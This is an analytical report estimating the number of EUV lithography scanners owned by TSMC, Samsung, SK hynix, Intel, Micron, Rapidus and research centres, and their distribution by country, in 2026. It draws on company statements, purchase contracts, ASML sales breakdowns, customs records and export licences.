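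The evidence is much better for some owners than for others. TSMC has stated its share of the world's machines and SK hynix has filed a purchase contract, but the evidence for Micron is little more than a place in a ranking. Because the owners' machine counts must add up to the world total, each figure can be checked against the rest.

### TSMC's share, converted into machines

TSMC said in August 2020 that it had about 50% of the world's installed EUV machines. According to *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024), the company told a symposium in May 2024 that its share was 42% in 2019 and 56% in a more recent year. The article's text dates the 56% to 2024, but its table lists it under 2023.

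To convert TSMC's share into a number of machines, we need the world total that TSMC used. Cutress reports that for the 2020 figure TSMC combined ASML's public statements with its own purchase records. TSMC therefore knew its own count exactly but had to estimate the world total. The best way to recover TSMC's count is to multiply its share by the total that ASML's figures implied at the time, even though that total includes some machines still in crates.

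| Share | Date assumed | World total | TSMC's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | End of 2018 | 27 | 11 |
| 42% | End of 2019 | 53 | 22 |
| 50% | June 2020 | 62 | 31 |
| 56% | March 2023 | 190 | 106 |
| 56% | End of 2023, recognised | 219 | 123 |
| 56% | End of 2023, shipped | about 234 | 131 |

The last row assumes that 15 machines were still awaiting revenue recognition at the end of 2023, as at the end of 2022.

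Cutress estimated 30 to 35 machines for 2020, using a slightly higher world total of 71. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Places Massive EUV Tools Order to Boost Capacity* gives 30 to 40, but that estimate also relies on TSMC's 50% figure, so it does not confirm the share.

### Testing the shares against tenfold growth

The shares can be checked against TSMC's statement in 2024 that it had ten times as many EUV machines as in 2019. If "2019" means the end of that year, TSMC had 22 machines then and would have reached about 223. But ASML had recognised sales of only 219 machines to all its customers by the end of 2023. If 223 machines were 56% of the total, the world would have had almost 400, which ASML will probably not have shipped until around the end of 2026.

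The figures are consistent if "2019" means the start of the year. TSMC had 11 machines then, and ten times that is 110, which is within the range of 106 to 131 that the 56% share implies for 2023.

If TSMC had 106 to 131 machines in 2023, it had about 11 to 13 when the tenfold growth began. If those were 42% of the total, the world had between 25 and 31 machines. ASML had shipped 27 by the end of December 2018 and 31 by the end of March 2019, so the 42% share almost certainly dates from the first months of 2019, around the time TSMC began producing chips with EUV.

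This result depends on leaving out the old development machines. *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* (Shilov, 2019) reports 31 EUV scanners installed worldwide in July 2018. ASML had shipped only 17 NXE:3400Bs by then, so about 14 of the 31 were older models. If TSMC had included such machines, its world total for the end of 2018 would have been around 40. TSMC's 42% share would then have been 17 machines, and ten times that is again too many. TSMC probably counted only production machines, as ASML did in its chart.

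The growth figure is rounded and may not cover exactly the same machines as TSMC's other figures. TSMC says its output of EUV wafers grew thirtyfold and each scanner's daily output doubled, but ten times as many scanners at twice the output would give only twentyfold growth. Some of the scanners TSMC counted in 2019 may have hardly begun production, which could explain the difference.

A share without an exact date is most misleading when the installed base is growing fast. The total number of machines shipped nearly doubled during 2019, so "42% in 2019" could mean anything from 11 machines to 22. It is also unclear whether the 56% refers to 2023 or 2024. That share would have meant about 123 scanners at the end of 2023 and about 147 at the end of 2024, a gap that is proportionally smaller than the one for 2019 but larger in number of machines.

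### Press counts of TSMC's machines

Press reports give a few direct counts. In *TSMC extends dominance of semiconductors with 56% share of global lithography systems*, Nenni cites an estimate by industry sources of TSMC's "acquisition" of 84 EUV systems in 2022 and more than 100 in 2023. Both numbers are far above what ASML delivered to all its customers in those years, so they must be the total number of machines TSMC owned rather than the number it bought each year.

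Both numbers are believable when read that way. ASML had shipped 150 machines by June 2022, and 84 is exactly 56% of 150, so someone may have calculated the 84 by applying TSMC's share to ASML's total. If so, it adds no new evidence. "More than 100" is consistent with the estimate of 123 for the end of 2023 but is too vague to improve it. The same sources put TSMC's total at about 10 machines in 2019, but they seem to have calculated this from the later figures and the tenfold growth.

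An older report is more useful because it does not rely on TSMC's stated share. According to KED Global's *Samsung to ramp up EUV scanners to take on foundry leader TSMC* (2021), Samsung had 25 scanners in March 2021, about half as many as TSMC, which gives TSMC around 50. The article also says TSMC had bought some 60% of the 75 machines ASML had produced since 2018, or 45. ASML had shipped 92 machines by the end of that March, so 45 to 50 would be 49% to 54% of them. This fits well between TSMC's own figures for 2020 and 2023.

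### TSMC in 2026

The 56% figure for TSMC's share is nearly three years old, and the world has gained about 130 machines since the end of 2023. TSMC now has about 196 machines if it took 56% of those as well, or about 175 if it took only 40%.

TSMC's share of new machines may have fallen, because makers of memory chips are buying far more scanners than before. SK hynix has ordered about 30, and Samsung has ordered about 20 for a new memory fab. Together, these orders make up about a third of the roughly 150 machines that ASML plans to build in 2026 and 2027, based on the capacity figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. But many of the ordered machines will not arrive until 2027, so they can't have reduced TSMC's share of the installed base by much yet.

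This census puts TSMC at 190 machines, or 54% of the total, which assumes it took just over half of those added since 2023. The range is 170 to 205, which corresponds to TSMC taking between 36% and 63% of the new machines.

### SK hynix and its purchase contract

The best recent evidence for any owner's fleet is for SK hynix. In September 2025 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that the company had around 20 EUV machines, including some for research, and wanted about 20 more by 2027 (summarised in TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027*, 2025). The company had started late. It was expected to have two machines by the end of 2021, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki that cited an earlier ETNews article. These figures imply that it added about five a year in between.

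On 24 March 2026 SK hynix notified the Korean authorities that it would buy EUV scanners from ASML for €6,913.4 million, or 11.95 trillion won, by the end of 2027. The order came to almost 10% of the company's total assets. Its size made the notice compulsory, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. A much larger company such as Samsung could presumably place the same order without announcing it.

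The notice gives a total price but not the number or model of the machines. Dividing the total by €231 million, the average price of a Low-NA scanner in the first half of 2026, gives 30 machines. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines* reports that the bank Bernstein also estimated about 30, up from an earlier forecast of 26. Bernstein's estimate gives some support to this figure, though limited, because the bank may well have done the same calculation.

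The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Machines |
|---|---|
| All Low-NA at €231 million | 30 |
| All Low-NA at €170–200 million, the price range given by heise online | 35–41 |
| All at 300–500 billion won, the range in Korean press reports | 24–40 |
| 10% of the sum for installation and upgrades, the rest at €231 million | 27 |
| Two High-NA machines at €400 million, the rest at €231 million | 28 |
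| 10% for installation and upgrades, two High-NA, the rest at €250 million | 24 |

heise online's price range is too low for the newest machines, so 35 to 41 is unlikely. The range in won comes from TrendForce's *SK hynix Commits $8B to ASML EUV Equipment by 2027* (2026), and its midpoint is close to €231 million at the exchange rate in the notice. The 10% for installation and upgrades is only an illustration. Seok, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, writes that the sum covers installation and modification as well as the scanners, but the notice does not split it. Most of these corrections lower the count, so the likely range is 24 to 32 rather than an even spread around 30.

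An order's value in euros is better to divide than its won or dollar equivalent, because ASML reports its average prices in euros. Seok notes that the final cost in won may change with the exchange rate. The price must also come from the same period as the order. KED Global put the price of a scanner at just over 200 billion won in 2021, about half today's price, so dividing an order from that time by today's price would count only about half the machines.

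The 30 machines in the contract probably include the 20 that SK hynix was already planning to add in 2025. Adding the 30 to the 20 it owned gives about 50 by the end of 2027. Adding the planned 20 as well would count them twice and give 70. The machines in an earlier purchase notice, from 2021, are probably among the 20 owned machines that ETNews counted, so they should not be added either.

Only a few of the new machines can have been assembled by the end of September 2026. Seok reports that they will arrive one after another over two years. If 30 machines arrive at an even rate over that period, starting in January 2026, about six would have arrived by late May, early enough to be assembled by the end of September. With one more from late 2025, SK hynix would have about 27 in total.

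Deliveries may have started more slowly. SK hynix's share prospectus filed in the United States in July, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), still listed the full 11.9 trillion won for EUV scanners as a planned use of the proceeds. The company pays for each machine when it acquires it, so few may have arrived by then. Alternatively, the company may have repeated the contract value without deducting payments already made. A range of 22 to 34 covers both possibilities, as well as the rounding in "around 20".

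### Samsung

Samsung is the second-largest owner, but the last direct count of its machines is more than five years old. KED Global reported in March 2021 that Samsung had 25 scanners and about 20 more on order. If all of those arrived by the end of 2023, Samsung had about 45. TSMC had 123 at that point and all other owners, including Samsung, had 96, which would leave 51 for Intel, SK hynix, Micron and the research centres. That is plausible, since SK hynix did not reach 20 until 2025.

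Samsung's estimated count for 2026 is 70, which is the world total of 350 minus an estimated 280 for all other owners. Any error in TSMC's count therefore changes Samsung's by the same amount in the opposite direction. Samsung would have 64 machines if TSMC still had exactly 56% of the world total, and 85 if TSMC's share had fallen to 50%. Allowing for errors in the smaller owners' counts as well gives Samsung a range of 55 to 90.

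If Samsung has 70 machines, it has added about nine a year since 2023, and its share of the world's total has fallen from 27% in March 2021 to 20%. Some decline is unsurprising, because TSMC's share rose over the same period and SK hynix, Intel and Micron all began buying in quantity.

Splitting Samsung's machines between logic chips (processors) and memory is harder still. A SemiWiki forum post noted that the split was unknown, and no later count has settled it. The only figure for logic comes from SemiMedia, which reported an order of 15 machines for Samsung's foundry business, which makes processors for other companies. The report equates 15 machines with half of ASML's shipments for the year, which dates it to 2019, when ASML planned to ship 30. The order was worth 3 trillion won, with delivery over three years.

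Fifteen machines would be 60% of the 25 that Samsung had in March 2021, although some of the 15 had probably not arrived by then. Applying 60% to Samsung's current total of 70 gives 42 machines for logic and 28 for memory. This split is a rough guess, and logic could have anywhere from 30 to 55.

The balance will probably shift next year. Samsung has reportedly ordered nearly 20 EUV machines for a new memory fab, with installation from the second quarter of 2027. The Technology Express' *Samsung Lands $7.4B EUV Deal for AI Chip Fab Expansion* values the EUV machines alone at more than 10 trillion won. Newsquawk's *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has reportedly ordered about 70 lithography tools* describes an order of about 70 machines, around 20 of them EUV, and leaves it unclear which of them the 10 trillion won covers. A Low-NA scanner costs about 400 billion won at the exchange rate in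 SK hynix's notice, so 20 would cost about 8 trillion, and the 10 trillion may well cover all 70 machines. Dividing the full 10 trillion by the price of a Low-NA scanner would give 25 EUV machines, about five more than reported.

The 2026 count should exclude these machines and the orders that followed. Eastmoney's *存储双雄争夺EUV光刻机 以支撑先进DRAM扩产 单家投资上限接近千亿* (2026) reported in November that Samsung and SK hynix were competing for EUV machines and might each spend up to 20 trillion won. That would buy each company about 50 Low-NA scanners at current prices, but the spending figure is an upper limit and may include orders they have already placed.

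### Intel, Micron and Rapidus

Intel has never published the number of its EUV scanners. In August 2020, Cutress had seen predictions that Intel owned at least 10 but could not confirm them. The 2025 ETNews report ranks the owners at the end of 2024 as TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. According to the report, 20 more machines would bring SK hynix level with Intel or ahead of it. SK hynix would then have about 40, so Intel probably had about 40 or somewhat fewer.

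The report doesn't specify whether it compares SK hynix's future total with Intel's current number or with a 2027 forecast. If it used a forecast, Intel has fewer scanners today. This census uses 40 for Intel in September 2026, with a range of 30 to 48.

The ranking is almost the only evidence for Micron's count. Micron was the last of the five large chipmakers to adopt EUV, and at the end of 2024 it had fewer scanners than SK hynix, which had about 20 nine months later. But Semiconductor Engineering lists Micron among the companies that use EUV in high-volume production, which would require more than one scanner. An estimate of 12, with a range of 5 to 20, fits this evidence but is little more than a guess.

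Rapidus has one documented scanner, the NXE:3800E that it installed in Hokkaido. heise online's *Lithography systems* says the company bought its first lithography systems in 2024 but doesn't say how many were EUV machines. Rapidus will probably need more than one EUV scanner to start volume production in 2027, so the central estimate is two and the highest is four.

GlobalFoundries, which gave up its two machines, and SMIC, which apparently never installed the one it ordered, both count as zero.

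### Who has the High-NA machines

Most of the High-NA machines have a known owner. ASML had recognised sales of six by the end of 2025, and public reports account for six at customers' sites:

- Intel had three. Patel and Koch describe two as fully installed in April 2025, and Intel accepted the third, a newer EXE:5200B, that December.
- TSMC had one.
- Samsung had one, an EXE:5000 at its Hwaseong campus. It was the third chipmaker to install its own High-NA machine, after Intel and TSMC, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Samsung takes delivery of first high-NA EUV system*.
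- SK hynix had one, an EXE:5200B. Christa, in *SK Hynix Installs ASML's High-NA EUV Scanner As the First Memory Manufacturer*, says that the company will use it for development first and for production later.

The machine still under assembly in July 2025 was supposedly Intel's, but it may have been SK hynix's. SK hynix announced six weeks later that it had installed one, although Intel needed six months to assemble an EXE:5200B. Either SK hynix announced its machine well before it was ready, or the one under assembly in July was already in Korea. Both companies had their machines by the end of 2025, so the count for 2026 is the same either way.

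ASML recognised three more High-NA sales in the first half of 2026, two of which may be Samsung's. Hwang, Kim and Park (2025) reported in the *Korea Economic Daily* that Samsung would pay 1.1 trillion won for two EXE:5200Bs, one due in late 2025 and the other in the first half of 2026. That is 550 billion won each, a reasonable price for a High-NA machine.

Nobody has publicly identified the buyer of the ninth machine. Intel is the most likely buyer, because it has begun using High-NA scanners for chips it sells and had reportedly contracted for six in total (TrendForce). TSMC seems to be in less of a hurry to adopt High-NA. In September 2026 it joined ASML in a plan to develop larger masks for High-NA, with a pilot line by 2031 and production readiness by 2033 (ASML, 2026).

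Reports on Intel's High-NA machines show how easily orders can be mistaken for delivered machines. Asia Business Daily's *Exposure Equipment That Enhances Microchip Performance* says that Intel had "secured" five to six in 2024, a full year of ASML's output. But Intel had only two by July 2025, so the five or six were evidently orders or reserved places in the queue.

This gives Intel four High-NA machines, Samsung three, and TSMC and SK hynix one each. Samsung's newest machine may still have been under assembly in September, and ASML may have delivered others during the third quarter, so the total of nine could be off by two or three.

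### Research centres

No published count by owner includes imec or the Albany centre. Several companies can share a machine at a research centre, so these centres need far fewer machines than a fab does. This census includes an estimated three machines of the newer models for all research centres combined.

The world total includes six older development machines that must also be assigned to owners. They are most likely in research centres, although a few may be in a chipmaker's laboratory. Adding them to the research centres brings that group to nine, with a range of 2 to 16. The group excludes the High-NA machine in ASML's Veldhoven laboratory.

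### The owners added together

The central estimates for late September 2026 add up to 350 because Samsung's figure is the total minus the other owners' figures, so the sum is not evidence that the individual figures are right.

| Owner | Low | Central | High | High-NA, central | Latest direct evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 170 | 190 | 205 | 1 | Company's stated share, 2023 | Fair |
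| Samsung | 55 | 70 | 90 | 3 | Press count, March 2021 | Weak |
| – of which logic | 30 | 42 | 55 | – | Press report of an order, 2019 | Very weak |
| – of which memory | 15 | 28 | 45 | – | None | Very weak |
| Intel | 30 | 40 | 48 | 4 | Press ranking, September 2025 | Weak |
| SK hynix | 22 | 27 | 34 | 1 | Press count, September 2025; contract, March 2026 | Good |
| Micron | 5 | 12 | 20 | 0 | Press ranking, September 2025 | Very weak |
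| Rapidus | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Report of one installed machine | Fair |
| Research centres and old development machines | 2 | 9 | 16 | 0 | No count | Very weak |
| **All owners** | – | **350** | – | **9** | | |

The low and high columns have no totals because the owners cannot all be at the same end of their ranges. The low figures add up to 285 and the high ones to 417, both far outside the realistic world range of 335 to 365.

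The world total also rules out some combinations of counts that are each plausible alone. If TSMC had only 170 machines and Samsung only 55, the other owners would need 125 to reach the total of 350, but their high figures add up to only 122. A low count for TSMC therefore makes a high count for Samsung more likely.

A new count for either TSMC or Samsung would be the most valuable evidence. Together they own about 260 machines, and that total is much more certain than the split between them, so a current figure for TSMC would narrow the range for Samsung. An exact count for Rapidus would hardly change any other row.

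Some errors in assigning machines to owners leave the world total unchanged. ASML bought back two machines in 2021, and anyone who missed this would have counted two too many for the original buyer and two too few for the next one. Relying on purchase contracts can lead to the same error, because a customer can postpone or give up a machine after announcing the order.

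## Locating the machines by country and site

Ownership gives only a rough idea of where the scanners are, because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron all have or are building EUV fabs in more than one country. The best list of sites comes from ASML, in a world map of existing and new EUV sites that Maas and colleagues showed in June 2023. The map has 19 labels, each naming an owner and a place, but no machine counts.

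Some labels cover far more than others. "IMEC Leuven" is one research centre in Belgium, while "tsmc Taiwan" and "Samsung Korea" each cover several sites. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and the Korean fabs of Samsung and SK hynix probably hold about 270 of the world's 350 machines, but they have only four of the 19 labels.

### The planned sites since 2023

Several sites that were new or unfinished in 2023 now make chips that require EUV, so they must have scanners. Intel started volume production at Leixlip in Ireland three months after ASML showed the map. TSMC followed in Arizona at the end of 2024 and in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, a year later. Intel's new Arizona fab began production in 2025. Rapidus received its NXE:3800E in Hokkaido in December 2024.

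Intel has dropped or postponed more of its planned sites than any other company. It abandoned its Magdeburg fab in Germany in July 2025, before any building had gone up. Earlier that year it had postponed the completion of its first Ohio fab to 2030. In June 2024, the Israeli press reported that Intel had halted its expansion in Israel. Samsung postponed the start of production at its Texas fab from 2024 to 2026.

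Micron's plans have changed since the 2023 map. The company broke ground in Clay, New York, only in January 2026, and it expects the first wafers from its new production fab in Boise, Idaho, in 2027. But in 2025 it installed an EUV scanner in Hiroshima, Japan, which is not on the map.

| Owner and site | First EUV scanner | Public count | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan (several sites) | before 2019 | none | in production |
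| TSMC, Kaohsiung | by 2025 | none | in production |
| TSMC, Arizona | by 2024 | none | in production, expanding |
| Samsung, South Korea (several sites) | by 2018 | 1 High-NA at Hwaseong | in production |
| Samsung, Texas | not confirmed | none | production postponed to 2026 |
| SK hynix, South Korea | 2021 | about 20 in September 2025, all sites | in production |
| Intel, Oregon | 2010s | probably 3 High-NA | development and production |
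| Intel, Arizona | by 2025 | none | in production |
| Intel, Leixlip | by 2023 | none | in production |
| Intel, Israel | none known | none | expansion halted in 2024 |
| Intel, Ohio | none | 0 | completion postponed to 2030 |
| Intel, Magdeburg | none | 0 | abandoned in 2025 |
| Micron, Taichung | probably by 2023 | none | in production |
| Micron, Boise (development) | probably by 2023 | none | development |
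| Micron, Boise (production) | none known | none | first wafers expected in 2027 |
| Micron, Clay | none | 0 | under construction |
| Micron, Hiroshima (not on the map) | 2025 | 1 at first | being equipped |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2024 | 1 | volume production planned for 2027 |
| imec, Leuven | by 2006 | none | research |
| Albany, New York | by 2006 | none | research |

The column of public counts is nearly empty. The only counts that might be complete are for sites with no machines and sites that had just received their first. Nobody has published a count for the fabs that hold most of the world's scanners. The figure for SK hynix covers the whole company, not individual fabs.

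The locations of ASML's offices give a little more evidence, because the scanners need ASML engineers close by. ASML's annual report for 2025 lists the countries and US states where it has locations, including Oregon, Arizona, Idaho, New York, Texas, Ireland and Israel. Ohio is not listed, which is consistent with the site there having no scanners. Being listed is much weaker evidence that a place has scanners, since ASML also has offices in China and Singapore, where it services older types of machine.

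### What sales by region can prove

ASML reports its system sales by region and by technology, but not by both together, so outsiders can't tell from these figures exactly how many EUV scanners went to South Korea, for example. The two breakdowns do, however, limit the range of possible numbers.

Suppose a region bought equipment worth R, and ASML's worldwide sales were E for EUV systems and N for everything else. At most, the region spent all of R on EUV, unless that is more than E. At least, it spent R − N, which is what remains if every non-EUV machine in the world went to that region:

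R − N ≤ EUV sales to the region ≤ the smaller of R and E

ASML's system sales were €6.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which just over €4.1 billion, about two thirds, came from EUV systems (ASML, 2026). South Korea accounted for 45% of total system sales.

Korea's 45% is a share of ASML's €6.3 billion in system sales, which makes it about €2.8 billion worth of systems. The results presentation by ASML (2026) gives that total in its regional chart, titled "Net system sales breakdown". heise online calls the 45% a share of revenue, which could mean ASML's total sales of €8.8 billion, including services and upgrades. In that case, ASML could have sold anywhere from zero to 16 EUV scanners in Korea, worth up to €3.9 billion.

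EUV sales to Korea were therefore between about €0.7 billion and €2.8 billion. ASML received €231 million for a Low-NA scanner in the first half of 2026, and High-NA machines cost more, so €240 million is a reasonable average price per machine. At that price, the sales correspond to 3 to 12 scanners.

Sales to China narrow the range to between 8 and 12 machines. According to Techzine's *ASML reports growth despite lower quarterly revenue*, China accounted for 19% of sales in the quarter, or about €1.2 billion. None of that was for EUV, so only about €0.95 billion of non-EUV equipment was left for the rest of the world. Even if all of it went to Korea, Korea must have spent at least €1.9 billion on EUV.

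The mix of models could change the Korean total slightly. ASML recognised two High-NA sales that quarter, and Samsung had reportedly agreed to pay 550 billion won, or about €320 million, for each of two such machines. If both sales were to Samsung, the Korean total would be 7 to 11.

The same method works for other regions and whole years. Taiwan's share for the quarter comes from Value the Markets' *ASML (NASDAQ: ASML) Boosts 2026 Outlook with €8.8B Q1 Results* (2026). For 2025, ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026) gives the shares of China, Taiwan and the United States, and Tom's Hardware adds South Korea. Tom's Hardware describes these as shares of the number of machines sold, but ICTbusiness describes them as shares of system sales, and ASML's chart is in euros. Li (2026) puts EUV at 48% of system revenue in 2025. On sales of €24.5 billion, that is €11.7 billion,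 or about €245 million for each of the 48 scanners.

| Region | Share, 2025 | EUV scanners, 2025 | Share, first quarter 2026 | EUV scanners, first quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25% | 6–25 | 45% | 8–12 |
| Taiwan | 22% | 3–22 | 23% | 2–6 |
| China | 33% | 0 | 19% | 0 |
| United States | 12% | 0–12 | in the row below | in the row below |
| Everywhere else | 8% | 0–8 | 13% | 0–3 |

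The ranges for 2025 are far wider because ASML sold much more non-EUV equipment outside China that year, about €4.7 billion, and any one region could have bought most of it. Combining Korea and Taiwan gives a higher minimum than adding their separate minimums, which total only nine scanners. Together the two countries bought systems worth €11.5 billion, of which at least €6.9 billion was for EUV, so they received at least 28 of the year's 48 scanners.

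In its tax report for 2025, ASML gives total sales of €0.5 billion for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including services and DUV machines. That would pay for two EUV scanners at most, so Ireland, Belgium and Israel together can hardly have gained more than one or two that year, unless Intel moved machines there from its American fabs.

The Korean result for early 2026 also helps estimate how many scanners each company owns. If SK hynix's order of about 30 scanners is arriving evenly over two years, about four of the 7 to 12 machines were for SK hynix and three to eight for Samsung. The central estimate of 70 machines for Samsung implies that it has added only about nine a year since 2023. The Korean result makes the bottom of Samsung's range, 55 machines, less likely, although it covers only one busy quarter and SK hynix may have received more of its order early.

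South Korea remained the largest market for new machines in the third quarter, followed by Taiwan and China. *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (박, 2026) cites Bloomberg for this ranking. Without percentages, the ranking is not enough to repeat the calculation.

### Customs statistics

Scanners are expensive and almost every one crosses a border, so import records could help narrow these ranges, but product codes are usually too broad to identify EUV scanners. Countries share codes up to six digits, and at that level one code, 8486.20, covers all machines for making semiconductor devices, including etching and deposition equipment. Some countries add digits that separate lithography from the rest, but even these generally do not distinguish EUV from DUV.

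Filtering by country of origin removes a lot of the other equipment, since most of it comes from the United States and Japan. That still leaves ASML's DUV scanners and other Dutch companies' equipment.

| Record | What it separates | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Korean and Taiwanese imports | Month, product code, country of origin | EUV or DUV, buyer, site |
| Japanese imports | The same, plus the customs office | EUV or DUV, buyer |
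| US imports | The same, plus the port and the state of destination | EUV or DUV, buyer |
| Irish imports | Month, product code, country | EUV or DUV; possibly the whole figure, to protect the companies |
| Dutch exports | Month, product code, destination country | EUV or DUV, buyer, site |
| Dutch export licences | Type of goods, destination, authorised value | Actual deliveries; anything sent within the EU |

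The American import data are the most promising because they are broken down by state. Intel is the only owner of EUV scanners in Oregon, so a $250 million jump in Dutch equipment imports there would probably mean one more scanner for Intel. In Arizona, the scanner could be for Intel or TSMC. Importers may also give the address of a warehouse instead of the fab.

Japan's records by customs office could distinguish scanners shipped to Rapidus in Hokkaido from those shipped to Micron in Hiroshima, provided the crates clear customs near the fab. Both sites have so few scanners that each new one would stand out.

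Ireland's machines are the hardest to count from trade statistics. Goods moving between EU countries don't pass through customs, so the statistics rely on reports from companies. Statistical offices can also withhold a figure that would reveal one company's business. ASML is the only seller and Intel is the only Irish buyer, so both have grounds to ask for this.

All of these records are harder to interpret because a scanner ships in many crates, which may not travel together. One of Intel's High-NA scanners came in 250. If 60% of a €230 million scanner arrived in March and the rest in April, the statistics would show €138 million and then €92 million, and neither amount would match the price of an EUV scanner. Under international customs rules, a machine that arrives in pieces still counts as a machine if the pieces are presented together. Modules that arrive separately may be recorded under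 the code for parts, along with spare parts and field upgrades. Counting only complete machines can therefore miss scanners, but adding all the parts would include many for machines already installed.

Fast shipments probably make this worse, since they can skip assembly at the factory. Item counts in customs data are then almost useless, and value is the better guide.

But the customs value may differ from the contract price. SK hynix is buying its scanners from ASML's Korean subsidiary. If the subsidiary is also the importer, the customs value would be what one part of ASML charges another. Dividing it by €231 million could then give the wrong number of machines, even in a month when only EUV scanners arrived.

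These records are still useful for timing. An analyst who knows from SK hynix's order that about 30 machines are due by the end of 2027 could look for months when Korean imports from the Netherlands rise sharply. That would show whether deliveries began early or late, which is the main uncertainty about how many machines SK hynix has today.

### Export licences

Export licences are more specific than customs codes. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that its EUV sales need export licences. The version of the control list published in the Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2023), separates EUV from older technology. One entry covers scanners with a light source wavelength below 193 nanometres, which in practice means EUV. Another covers scanners at 193 nanometres or above that meet certain limits on feature size and on how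 precisely layers line up.

The Netherlands also has to publish more about EUV than about DUV. According to Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China from 'dual use' export* (2025), the foreign ministry must disclose licences for goods on the EU's list of sensitive items, such as EUV scanners. In September 2023 it decided not to disclose licences for the DUV machines on a separate Dutch list, because the figures could easily be traced to individual companies. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX criticised this as added secrecy. The omission helps an EUV census, though, because it keeps billions of euros' worth of DUV machines out of the published figures.

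The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that its public lists contain all the licences it has granted. It pointed to a regular report, running to June 2025, on exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses). The claim seems to conflict with what the ministry told Reuters, unless it meant only goods on the European lists. A missing entry is evidence that no export took place only if the lists cover the goods in question.

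Export licences also don't show how many scanners were delivered, or when. The Dutch government's *Dutch Export Policy on Strategic Goods in 2023* (2025) reports on licences issued, but a company can receive a licence in one year and ship the following year, or never. One licence may also cover several machines.

European export totals by destination can mislead because they depend on the type of licence counted. In a dual-use report from the Council of the European Union, the leading destinations for individual and general licences are China (25%), the United States (21%), Britain and South Korea (7% each) and Ukraine (3%). Taiwan has more EUV scanners than the rest of the world combined but is not among them. According to the report, the ranking understates Taiwan's importance because Taiwan receives large volumes under global licences, which can cover many shipments and destinations. General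 licences have the opposite effect, raising the share of the countries they cover. The most important one, EU001, accounts for €8.6 billion and covers a fixed group of friendly countries, including the United States and Japan. ASML may be able to use it to ship scanners to those countries without a separate licence for each sale.

Shipments within the EU do not appear in these records. ABC News' *The Dutch government is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines* describes the licence rule for DUV machines as applying to buyers outside the EU, and the European dual-use rules set the same limit for most goods. Scanners for Leixlip and Leuven therefore need no export licence.

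ASML has delivered no EUV scanners to mainland China because the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship them to Chinese customers, as The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports.

The licence totals alone could not have established this, because a country's total covers too many kinds of goods to show whether it includes a particular machine. Reuters reports €253 million of dual-use exports to China in 2023, about the price of one scanner, and slightly more to Switzerland, which has no EUV fab.

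### What is visible from outside

Company announcements are the most direct evidence for a single site. Rapidus showed its first scanner in Hokkaido, Intel showed its first High-NA machine in Oregon, and reports place SK hynix's and Samsung's first High-NA machines in Korea. But chipmakers have a reason to publicise the first scanner in a country or the first of a new model, and very little reason to mention later ones. Announcements therefore cover Japan and High-NA machines well, but cover almost none of the scanners in Taiwan's large fabs.

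An announcement that production has started can also be evidence that a site has EUV scanners, but not of how many. TSMC has not published the number it has in Arizona, but it could not make its 4-nanometre chips there without several.

Satellite images are useful for confirming that a site has no scanners. A scanner needs a finished clean room, so a site that is still a field, as in Magdeburg, or only foundations, as in Clay, cannot have one. Images taken over several months can also show whether construction in Ohio or Boise is on schedule, and therefore when the first scanners could arrive.

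Once the building has a roof, the images are much less useful because they don't show the clean room or the supporting equipment, much of which stands on the floor below the EUV scanner. The floor area sets a loose upper limit on the number of scanners, but most of a fab's floor holds other equipment, and a company may leave part of a new building empty for years. Intel and Samsung both have reasons to finish a shell before they have customers for its output.

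Trucks and crates at the loading dock don't show that a fab has EUV scanners either, because etching machines and DUV scanners arrive the same way. A new substation is somewhat better evidence. Melvin, the Synopsys engineer, told Semiconductor Engineering that a fleet of EUV scanners can need one, but a substation that serves a whole fab doesn't show how much of its power goes to scanners.

Satellite images and press photographs cannot show whether a fab has ten EUV scanners or fifteen, though someone inside the building could count them in an afternoon.

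### The count by country

The count by country divides each owner's total among the countries where that owner has EUV fabs. All of SK hynix's known scanners are in South Korea, and all of Rapidus's are in Japan. The splits for the other owners are estimates based on which fabs are in production and on regional sales, which limit how many scanners each region could have.

TSMC's Arizona site has perhaps 12 of the company's 190 scanners. Sales to the US limit how many it could have. The US can have received at most 12 EUV scanners in 2025. In 2024 it accounted for 17% of ASML's system sales, or €3.7 billion, enough for 15 scanners at 2025 prices or 22 at the lower prices of early 2023. American fabs therefore gained at most 27 to 34 in two years, and the true number must be lower because the same money also paid for DUV machines. Those scanners were divided among TSMC, Intel, Samsung and Micron.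 A range of 5 to 20 for Arizona allows for some machines before 2024 and more in 2026.

Intel probably has about 30 of its 40 scanners in Oregon and Arizona and about 10 in Leixlip, Ireland, though the Irish total could be anywhere from 5 to 16. Low European sales in 2025 suggest that Leixlip has not added many scanners recently, but they don't limit its total because its first machines arrived before then.

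Three of Samsung's 70 scanners (range zero to eight) are assigned to Texas, where production was due to begin in 2026. Of Micron's 12, eight are assigned to Taiwan, two to Japan and two to Idaho. Of the nine research and development machines, five are assigned to the United States and four to Belgium.

| Country | Low | Central | High | Central estimate by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 160 | 186 | 205 | TSMC 178, Micron 8 |
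| South Korea | 78 | 94 | 118 | Samsung 67, SK hynix 27 |
| United States | 35 | 52 | 68 | Intel 30, TSMC 12, research 5, Samsung 3, Micron 2 |
| Ireland | 5 | 10 | 16 | Intel 10 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 | 8 | Micron 2, Rapidus 2 |
| Belgium | 1 | 4 | 7 | imec 4 |
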